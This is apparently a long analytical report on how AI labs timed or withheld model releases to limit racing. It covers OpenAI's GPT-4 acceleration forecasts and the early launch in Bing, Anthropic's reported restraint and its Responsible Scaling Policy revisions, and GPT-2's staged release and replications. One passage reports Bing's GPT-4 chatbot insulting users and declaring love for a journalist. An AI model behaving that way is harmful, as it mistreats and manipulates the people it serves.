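| Questions | Nothing | The wording |
| Forecasts | Delay and less publicity would reduce acceleration | Probabilities, effect sizes, and how much the forecasters disagreed |
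| Use of the results | Nothing | Who at OpenAI saw them, and when |

The most important omission from OpenAI's summary is the size of the effects. Almost anyone would guess that launching a powerful model later and more quietly would spur competitors less, and forecasters are useful because they can estimate how much less. The summary is consistent with a delay that cut the chance of a rival's crash programme from 60% to 30%, which would deserve serious thought, or from 60% to 58%, which would hardly be worth the trouble.

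The date of the exercise is also unknown, and it might have affected the forecasts a great deal. In October 2022, forecasters could not have known that ChatGPT would soon set off a rush of investment and rival products. By February 2023, they would have been estimating how much GPT-4 could add to a race already under way. OpenAI would have needed the later forecasts to decide on a March launch.

Choosing forecasters by track record excludes people who are well known but often wrong, and it avoids relying on staff who want to launch. But people with a good general record may not be good at forecasting AI. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review, looks back at commissioned forecasts of AI scores on mathematics problems and a broad set of exam questions. After the first year, the true scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions, and AI experts had also underestimated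 progress. Forecasters who make this mistake will predict that rivals catch up later than they actually will, whatever the launch plan. The difference they predict between two plans could still be about right, because the same error affects both.

### The people behind the exercise

The technical report's contributor list names Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker under "Acceleration forecasting". They probably ran the exercise rather than made the forecasts, since OpenAI wrote that it had recruited the forecasters. All four are also listed as adversarial testers and system card contributors.

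Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and researched how advanced AI might affect international security, according to *Sarah Shoker*, a Lawfare author profile. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's policy team after writing a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that 2021 post a "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. *Introducing AI 2027* also says OpenAI limited how much he could speculate in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 after a dramatic split with the company and has since spoken publicly about its conduct. But neither he nor any of the forecasters has given a public account of the exercise that would fill the gaps in the table.

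### Effects abroad and the limits of a quiet launch

OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and what speeds up AI development in general. It concluded that the model's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. People who hear about GPT-4 but cannot use it, or do not want to depend on an American company, may want a local version. Baidu's Ernie met this kind of demand in China, but GPT-4 cannot have prompted Ernie, because Baidu had announced it before GPT-4 launched.

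OpenAI also found many structural factors that can speed up development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and the practical know-how that scientists share. The list also included existing export control agreements, even though governments use export controls to slow other countries down. OpenAI did not explain this, but a likely explanation is that a country cut off from foreign technology has more reason to build its own. Developers can't control most of these factors, so a launch plan can affect how strongly other countries want a rival product but not how well placed they are to build one.

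OpenAI was sceptical about quiet launches. It wrote that recent deployments (presumably ChatGPT's) had shown the limits of this approach, especially when a model offers something new that ordinary people can easily use.

Publicity may still make a difference. ChatGPT might have drawn more attention with a full campaign, and the forecasters compared GPT-4's launch with GPT-3's, not with a launch without any publicity. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4's results, though it kept its methods secret. The technical report's abstract announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and the contributor list names 14 people under "Communications".

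### Microsoft gives the public GPT-4 before its launch

By mid-March 2023, some members of the public had already been using GPT-4 for five weeks through Microsoft's new Bing. Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February and described the underlying model only as more powerful than ChatGPT. On 14 March, it confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4. If release means any access for people outside the developer, OpenAI's hold ended on 7 February, after five to six months.

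Microsoft's launch was openly competitive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted Google to respond, adding: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list and did not name the model, which looks like a staged release combined with an unusual sort of quiet launch. Within days, the chatbot was insulting some users and declaring its love for a New York Times columnist, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. GPT-4 therefore reached the public early, in a product meant to provoke a rival and with behaviour that Microsoft had to correct, which are the conditions OpenAI warned about in its definition of acceleration risk.

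Section 2.12 does not mention Bing. The technical report thanks the Bing team for its partnership on "safe deployment" but does not explain how the early launch fitted with OpenAI's concern about racing. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied the computers used to train GPT-4, so OpenAI may have found it hard to refuse the early launch.

An earlier test raises more doubt about who controlled the hold. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the two companies' joint board for reviewing such releases. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in those tests. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had included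 results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The Indian tests are very unlikely to have led anyone to speed up, since almost nobody knew which model they used. They still matter to the forecasts, which rested on the assumption that OpenAI could choose the launch date. If a partner could give users access to the model first, OpenAI should also have asked the forecasters about the partner's plans.

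### Why OpenAI did not wait another six months

Critics noticed on the day of the launch that OpenAI had clearly described the dangers of racing and asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce them, but hadn't fully answered their advice. The forecasters had in effect recommended a quieter and later launch. OpenAI gave a reason for doubting the advice about a quieter launch but none for rejecting a later one. On the critics' reading, the exercise let the company show concern about acceleration without changing its plans. Some readers also pointed out that OpenAI had developed GPT-4 very quickly before holding it for months, which makes it hard to call the whole project a slowdown.

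OpenAI's choice is easier to defend if the forecasters predicted only a small effect. Waiting another six months from March would have moved the launch to September 2023. The company had already waited about seven months, and a second delay might have achieved less than the first. It would also have meant lost revenue and kept a useful product from customers. OpenAI described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from how people used the model. A forecast about acceleration concerns only the risk, so OpenAI could accept it and still launch. This is the most plausible defence, and publishing the forecasts could have made it much stronger.

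Another defence is that the race had already started. By March 2023 Google and Microsoft had both presented chatbots, and investors were looking for others to fund. Withholding GPT-4 would not have undone that. But GPT-4 was a large step beyond what rivals had shown. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, while the best result from any other language model was 75.2%, even with extra training for such tests. A rival that had just caught up with ChatGPT now had a much higher target, and a reason to ask investors for more money to reach it.

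OpenAI may also have feared that a competitor would launch first. If Anthropic or Google had produced a model as good as GPT-4 by the summer, OpenAI would have given up its lead and delayed the race by only a few months. How much a longer wait could have slowed rivals depends on how long they needed to catch up. OpenAI could not have known this in March 2023, so it made sense to ask forecasters, but that uncertainty does not justify keeping their answers private.

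The case for waiting was also weaker by then because Microsoft was already serving GPT-4 to the public through Bing. A further delay would have held back the name, the test scores and direct access for programmers, but not the model itself. Removing it from Bing as well would have meant a serious dispute with OpenAI's most important partner. OpenAI itself did not offer any of these defences, and they are not all consistent. For example, if the race was already unstoppable, it is unclear why OpenAI had waited in the earlier months partly out of concern about acceleration.

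### How a better exercise could work

Suppose OpenAI had asked forecasters a single question in February 2023: by 31 March 2024, will at least two other companies have released models that score 80% or more on MMLU? The threshold is between the best competitor's result at the time, 75.2%, and GPT-4's 86.4%. The deadline is the same whichever launch date OpenAI chooses, because acceleration means that something happens on an earlier date.

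Each forecaster gives two probabilities, one assuming GPT-4 launches on 14 March 2023 and the other assuming it launches on 14 September. The numbers here are invented.

| Forecaster | If the launch is in March | If the launch is in September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| C | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| D | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| E | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
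| Average | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

On average, these forecasters think a six-month delay would lower the chance of two strong rivals by 10 percentage points. Before seeing the forecasts, OpenAI should write down how large a reduction would persuade it to wait. If it had chosen 15 points, it would launch in March. Critics could still say that 15 was too high, but they wouldn't have to guess how OpenAI made its decision.

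After the deadline, OpenAI can score the March forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Google and Anthropic both released models above the threshold in early 2024, so the answer would have been yes. Forecaster C would get (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, and forecaster D would get (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25.

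Nobody can score the September forecasts this way, because the September launch never happened. This is a serious weakness, since the estimated effect of the delay depends on both columns. A forecaster who wanted OpenAI to wait could put 10% in the September column with no effect on their score.

One remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the judgement of another group of skilled forecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a forecasting tournament that used it for questions that would take too long to resolve. If a separate panel put the September probability at 52%, forecaster A would score (0.55 − 0.52)² = 0.0009 and forecaster C would score (0.75 − 0.52)² = 0.0529. The method penalises careless or slanted answers. It cannot detect an error that both groups share, so other practices from the tournament would also help. Its participants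 included AI experts as well as forecasters with strong records, and they wrote out their reasoning for prizes and revised their forecasts in several stages of discussion.

A lottery would be more reliable. OpenAI could announce that it will pick the September date with a small probability *q*, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster believes that the answer would be yes with probability *π* after a September launch, and reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is *q*[*π*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *π*)*p*²]. For any *q* above zero, however small, this is lowest when *p* = *π*, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they actually believe.

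The lottery would also make the release date independent of what OpenAI learns about GPT-4 and its rivals. Without it, forecasters might think that OpenAI would delay only if it found a dangerous flaw in the model or learned that its rivals were far behind. Their September forecasts would then reflect those circumstances rather than the effect of the delay. Few companies would use a lottery to choose the launch date of their most valuable product, but one might accept it for a smaller choice, such as the order in which countries get access.

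The MMLU question covers only timelines, which are one part of acceleration risk. OpenAI would need other questions about safety standards, such as how many weeks rivals give outside testers before a launch. It should also repeat the MMLU question with a later deadline. If the gap between March and September had disappeared by the end of 2024, the delay would only have postponed the rival models. The postponement might still be worthwhile if people used the extra months well.

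### Whether anyone repeated the exercise

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it prepared for launch by having outside experts red-team the model, creating measurements and safeguards based on their findings, and evaluating the model under its Preparedness Framework. The framework grades models by dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. A developer can test for these capabilities by itself, but whether a launch accelerates competition depends on how other companies and governments respond.

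As of late 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI or any other developer has included a forecast of acceleration in a later system card. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its approach was still experimental and that it was working on more reliable estimates, but it does not appear to have published any. It may have continued the work privately. A company has reason to keep such forecasts private, since one that favours waiting would make a launch harder to justify.

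## Anthropic's reported practice of not releasing ahead of rivals, 2022 to 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, it justified the timing by comparing Claude with what the public could already use. Many people who followed the company took this to reflect a standing practice of building models at or near the frontier for its researchers to study, but releasing only those that did not advance the public frontier.

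Anthropic never publicly committed to avoiding releases ahead of its rivals. At least two people believed, after private conversations with Amodei, that this was the company's policy, and for about a year its releases were consistent with it. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. Some people who had expected the company to hold back accused it of breaking a promise, but others disputed that it had made one.

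### How strong the evidence is

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own publications. In *Core views*, Anthropic divided its research into capabilities work, which makes models better at any sort of task; alignment capabilities, which develops ways to make models more helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which tests whether those methods work. Its stated reason for keeping capabilities work unpublished was that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrations.

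The line about publication covers research papers, not products. The line about demonstrations is closer to a rule on releases, but a company can follow it and still go ahead with a demonstration after thinking carefully about it.

Even as a rule about papers, the practice left a large gap, because Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, as alignment work that it could publish. A rival can use a published method for making chatbots more helpful to build a better product, however the method is classified. Anthropic acknowledged that AI safety researchers often debate whether this "really" was safety research, since the method also makes money.

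Amodei's recorded interviews are the next best evidence. On a podcast in 2023, he said Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2022, but that once the field had changed, the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". On another podcast, he said Anthropic should not build models far bigger than everyone else's or "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models or the latest advances". He wanted the company to have models reasonably close to the state of the art so that it could do safety research. These remarks suggest that Anthropic preferred to follow rather than lead, but Amodei did not say that it would never lead.

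The clearest descriptions of a rule come from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. A pseudonymous essayist who spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 gave a fuller account after Claude 3 came out. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models, release only its "second-best models", and wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without feeding a race.

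These two accounts are somewhat credible because they agree and come from quite different people. But both are recollections, and neither man has published notes from the time. At least one later retelling also attributes the essayist's words to Moskovitz, which makes his account look more detailed than it is. A critic of Anthropic has reported that a former executive of FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, had the same understanding, but that report is second-hand.

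Anthropic's staff have mostly described the practice as looser than a commitment. One employee, who joined in 2023, wrote that colleagues certainly talked about thinking carefully about when to release models, but that he had always taken this as general strategy. A forum writer replied that, according to another employee, the belief that it was a commitment was widespread in 2022. After a private exchange about what that employee had said, the first employee disputed the description. Others at the company told another forum writer that Anthropic might have generally been trying to hold back a couple of years earlier, but that this was never an explicit policy.

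Anthropic's employees have an obvious reason to deny that the company broke a promise, but they concede that it may have tried to hold back for a time, which is most of what outsiders believed. Employees and outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic was free to stop holding back, and nobody has produced a document or recorded interview in which it promised to continue.

### From Claude 1 to Claude 3 Opus

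The first two generations of Claude were consistent with the reported practice. Claude 1 came out on the same day as GPT-4, which was stronger. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could take in longer documents than its main competitors but was still substantially weaker than GPT-4 overall.

This record is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI, had less computing power, and would probably have trailed it anyway. Anthropic could show restraint only by keeping private a model that was better than any rival's, and the only known case from these years is the original Claude in 2022.

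Anthropic announced three Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, the most capable of which was Opus. It wrote in the announcement, carried by AIwire (2024), that Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks, including tests of undergraduate knowledge, graduate-level reasoning and basic mathematics, and described the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". According to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic announces the new Claude 3 family of models*, Opus scored 90.7% on a multilingual mathematics test without any worked examples, while GPT-4 had scored 74.5% with eight.

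*Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4* (2024) noted that Opus did not win every comparison, and found Anthropic's claims more credible for that reason. But OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the year since its launch, and one participant in the later dispute said that a November 2023 version beat Opus on benchmarks. The same participant said that Opus was well ahead of the original GPT-4 only on graduate-level science questions. If so, Opus advanced the public frontier slightly or not at all.

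Anthropic's marketing is harder to reconcile with Amodei's earlier statements. In the announcement, the company wrote that it did not believe model intelligence was anywhere near its limits and planned frequent updates over the following months. Both claims could encourage investors and competitors to expect faster progress. So even if Opus was no better than OpenAI's newest model, the launch helped create the sort of excitement Amodei had said Anthropic should avoid.

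### Broken promise, changed policy or no promise

Critics argued that if Opus outperformed its peers, as Anthropic advertised, the company had misled the people it had led to expect restraint, and that otherwise its advertising was misleading. They also argued that this expectation had helped Anthropic by making engineers who feared an AI race more willing to work there and people worried about AI risk more willing to support it. The critics said Anthropic must have known what these people believed but never corrected them.

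The critics argued that if a chief executive repeatedly gives supporters the same reassuring impression, and they act on it, he owes them an explanation when the plan changes, even if he never promised anything in writing. They thought this duty was especially strong for a company whose own founders believed its technology could be catastrophic. They also thought that anyone Amodei had misled about releases, even by accident, had less reason to trust his other assurances about safety.

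Anthropic's defenders answered that the critics had treated an intention as a promise. *Core views* mentions not wishing to advance capabilities as a reason for keeping some papers private, in a passage about categories of research. People often describe their current intentions without promising to keep them forever, and plans in a fast-moving field are likely to change. Some defenders added that Claude 3 wouldn't have broken such a promise anyway, since OpenAI had released a comparable model a year earlier.

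A third explanation is that Anthropic did intend to hold back in 2022 and later changed its mind. ChatGPT had started the race that Amodei wanted to avoid, and in September 2023 Anthropic adopted a formal safety policy. The employee who joined in 2023 described the newer strategy as building and releasing models within the limits of that policy. Critics replied that the policy did not indicate a change, because a company could follow it whether it stayed behind the frontier or led it.

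The evidence best fits a change in Anthropic's policy. This explains why two people heard roughly the same plan, why employees remember something like it, and why Anthropic behaved differently by 2024. Anthropic may still have misled people, since it never announced the change. How serious that was depends on whether Amodei privately described a plan or made a promise, though a hopeful listener could have come away with the same impression from either.

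Anthropic's pitch to investors complicates this explanation. In a leaked document, the company predicted that the developers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars if they knew Anthropic planned never to release a better product than its main competitor.

The essayist who had spoken to Amodei saw no contradiction, because a company can train the best model without releasing it. A competitor thinking of spending $10 billion to overtake the leaders would have to consider that they might respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had held back. Two leading companies could thus keep others out of the market while the public used weaker models. On this theory, holding back might slow the race by discouraging new entrants, but it would also protect Anthropic's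 profits. An outsider could not tell from the release dates which purpose it served.

### Whether a safety-minded developer needs to lead

The best argument for dropping the practice is that a developer has to be at the frontier to influence what happens there. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 Charter. For Anthropic, the argument has two parts, and only one requires releasing frontier models.

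A private frontier model is enough for safety research, and for producing evidence of danger that people will take seriously. But influence over other companies depends on customers, recruits and reputation, which are hard to win with products that are always second-best. A company that earns less also has less to spend on its next model, so even its private models may eventually fall behind the frontier.

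Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better safety practices, partly because they compete with it for staff, but acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thought those practices were still woefully inadequate, and noted that Amodei himself had admitted a company can encourage better practices from second place.

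Amodei had written that his approach works to some extent without a lead, but less powerfully. The case for Anthropic moving from second place to first therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth the extra pressure on everyone else. Neither man offered an estimate. If rivals copy a safety practice because job candidates ask about it, the practice would probably spread almost as well from a company in a close second place, but investors pay most attention to whoever is first.

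By 2025 Anthropic was openly competing to have the best model and no longer waited for a rival to release first, whatever it had intended in 2022. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported that the company called Claude 4 Opus the world's best model at coding.

### What the first Responsible Scaling Policy required

In *Core views*, Anthropic announced that it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It put this into practice six months later, in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

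The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of safeguards. If tests suggested that a model could, for example, significantly help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and theft before releasing it, even if a rival was about to launch. But the policy gave Anthropic no reason to hold back a model that met these standards, even if it was far ahead of rivals' models.

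Under the RSP, Anthropic assessed whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders had understood the company to be also weighing whether a release would push competitors to move faster, but the RSP did not make that reported practice formal policy. Claude 3 Opus could therefore satisfy the RSP even if its launch intensified competition. When Anthropic kept a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in 2026, its stated concern was misuse.

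Until October 2024, Anthropic's basic security standard included a commitment to protect models against distillation, one of the ways rivals can learn from a release. The company removed the commitment because the models it covered were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection. This makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but a company trying to avoid helping competitors would want to prevent distillation of harmless models too.

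In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, warning that progress might outpace its ability to assess new risks. The threshold addressed the risk of a model speeding up its users' research, but did not cover a release that only prompted competitors to spend more or launch sooner.

### Version 3.0 and the condition on holding a lead

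In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

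Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another of the company's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to add costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

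The new conditions appear in an appendix on competitors. The condition about having a lead applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, it will delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

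Under a separate condition for close competition, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. The delay would last until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Conditional promises of this kind might help developers escape a prisoner's dilemma, but a single careless competitor would free Anthropic from this one. Anthropic would still have to keep the safeguards it promised regardless of what rivals do, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

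The table compares the rules in five situations, assuming the model is dangerous enough for both versions of the policy to apply. A "safety case" is a strong argument that Anthropic has contained the risk.

| Situation | Reported practice | RSP before 2026 | RSP version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is far ahead and has a safety case | Hold back | May release | May release |
| Anthropic is far ahead and has no safety case | Hold back | Hold back | Delay while the lead lasts |
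| Anthropic is slightly ahead of a careless rival and has no safety case | Hold back | Hold back | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic is slightly ahead, and only its rivals have safety cases | Hold back | Hold back | Delay until it matches them |
| A rival has released an equally good model, and Anthropic has a safety case | May release | May release | May release |

Version 3.0 resembles the reported practice in that Anthropic is more likely to hold back when it is ahead, but the reasoning is almost the opposite. In 2022 a lead was a reason to wait because releasing the model might make others speed up. In 2026 a lead lets Anthropic spend time on safety without losing first place. This difference matters most in the first row. If Anthropic had a safe model far better than its competitors' models, releasing it might accelerate them a great deal, and no version of the policy would prevent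 the release.

The condition about having a lead may rarely apply. "Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, so ordinary frontier models would not qualify. Anthropic also did not define "soon" or "significant". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considered a six-week postponement substantial because the leading American companies are so close. With gaps that small, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close, especially because competitors keep their best models private.

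Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applied. Because the obligation applies only when there is clear evidence that the company leads, it can proceed when it is uncertain. The condition also recreates the incentive problem that GovAI described, because a company that must delay only if it concludes that it is well ahead has a reason to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

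Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the rewrite as dropping a pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, partly disputed this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

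In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The reader found it odd to interpret this as an offer to delay only if other companies did too. As in the disagreement over Claude 3, supporters had relied on a firmer promise than Anthropic thought it had made. This time, though, Anthropic had published a text that outsiders could check, it announced the change, and one of the people responsible explained it.

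Anthropic soon clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to improve safety. This leaves Anthropic free to wait, but competitors cannot rely on it doing so. In November, Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy's condition on a lead probably did not require this pause, given how close Anthropic's rivals were.

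EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic suggested that rules against deploying dangerous models might need an added element on the pace of AI development. The roadmap treats the speed of research separately from the safeguards on any particular model.

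## Two models withheld over misuse: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. Both companies said they were worried about misuse, not about accelerating their competitors. The cases are still relevant because they show how long one developer can keep a capability from others by withholding a model. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the first Claude in 2022, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced these models while withholding them, so we can date other developers' efforts to match them.

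### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of the model. It took almost nine months to release the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of full size |
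|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the largest model, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It expected that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but thought that withholding this material would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

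In 2019, OpenAI also wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI research that nobody could control work on them without slowing the whole field, which it presented as a difficulty. Four years later, with GPT-4, it asked forecasters how to reduce acceleration.

OpenAI's staff had motives besides preventing misuse. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who wanted to set a precedent. He thought that unless researchers started changing their publication habits then, they would not be ready when doing so became very important. Google also influenced how OpenAI presented GPT-2. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote in a blog post that a related system might one day generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish such work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion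 first.

### Who copied GPT-2, and who published a copy

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. None had yet published a model as large as the full version.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, came close to releasing a full-size copy of GPT-2. In June he announced that he had trained one and planned to publish it on 1 July. He had worked on it for about 200 hours, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The day after his announcement, OpenAI's staff explained to him how propagandists might use the model, but he still intended to release it.

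Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, then changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris conceded that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but argued that developers of more dangerous systems would need to be able to take their time, and that publishing the copy would undermine an early attempt to make this normal. This argument is more about race dynamics than misuse. Leahy announced six days after his first post that he would not publish. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes him at length, his copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so publishing it would have given propagandists nothing new.

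Several organisations also held back models. Hugging Face, a company that usually shared its research openly, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger but released only a small model out of respect for its colleagues there. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. The senior OpenAI employee attributed this decision to fear of bad publicity. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that specialised in writing fake news. They initially kept the largest version off the internet but gave it to researchers who asked by email.

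On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to counter machine-written text. Their copy did slightly worse than the original on most measures but better than the version OpenAI had just released.

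That figure is an uncertain measure of the cost. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project used about $500,000 of computing because the students trained ten models, the first of which was the best. He thought a patient person could have trained one for less than $10,000. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a comparable model in 2024 at around $20.

Like Leahy, the students did not pay for their computing. Google gave it to them to show off its own chips, which competed with Nvidia's. Google's cloud team asked the students to publish quietly because it did not want newspapers to report that it was handing out dangerous computing power. Withholding a model can therefore fail because a supplier profits from helping others copy it, even if no rival laboratory wants to publish one.

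In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users more precise control over the style and content of the text. The Grover team released its largest model that month too, pointing out that similar models were already public. OpenAI followed with the full GPT-2 in November, and the senior employee acknowledged that the availability of similar models had contributed to the decision.

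Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2. Several groups could have published such a model sooner, so part of the delay was due to their willingness to follow OpenAI's lead.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own experiment. In August it described coordination between developers as "difficult, but possible". In a longer report on release strategies, OpenAI judged both the staged release and its agreements with outside researchers worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. It also found in the report that the machine-written disinformation it feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. That might mean the delay helped, but people had been able to download comparable models since August, so OpenAI had probably overestimated the immediate danger.

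### Whether withholding GPT-2 drew more attention to it

OpenAI would probably have attracted less attention by simply releasing GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, argued that good results from OpenAI were unsurprising and that withholding the model made the announcement special. The news coverage was largely about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic researchers had reacted mostly negatively, with some accusing OpenAI of withholding the model for publicity.

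OpenAI could hardly have avoided this accusation. A developer that calls its model dangerous is also claiming that the model can do something new, and other researchers will take that as a bid for credit. OpenAI could have withheld GPT-2 without announcing it, but that would not have set the precedent its staff wanted.

The extra attention had mixed effects on people who might copy the model. Leahy said OpenAI had made GPT-2 a "myth", and that replicating something scary seemed much cooler to him than something ordinary. But he thought the publicity discouraged established researchers, who had reputations to protect. The decisions by Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and Nvidia are consistent with his view that it discouraged them.

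Withholding the full GPT-2 model also led some people to learn how to reproduce it. If OpenAI had published it in February, nobody would have needed to rebuild it, and Leahy, who had never used Google's AI chips or built this kind of model before, would have had less reason to learn how. But researchers could also have started improving the full model six months earlier. It is hard to say whether publishing it in February would have sped up the field more than withholding it did.

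### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Fortune had already reported on a leak in March that described the model as larger and more intelligent than Anthropic's best public models.

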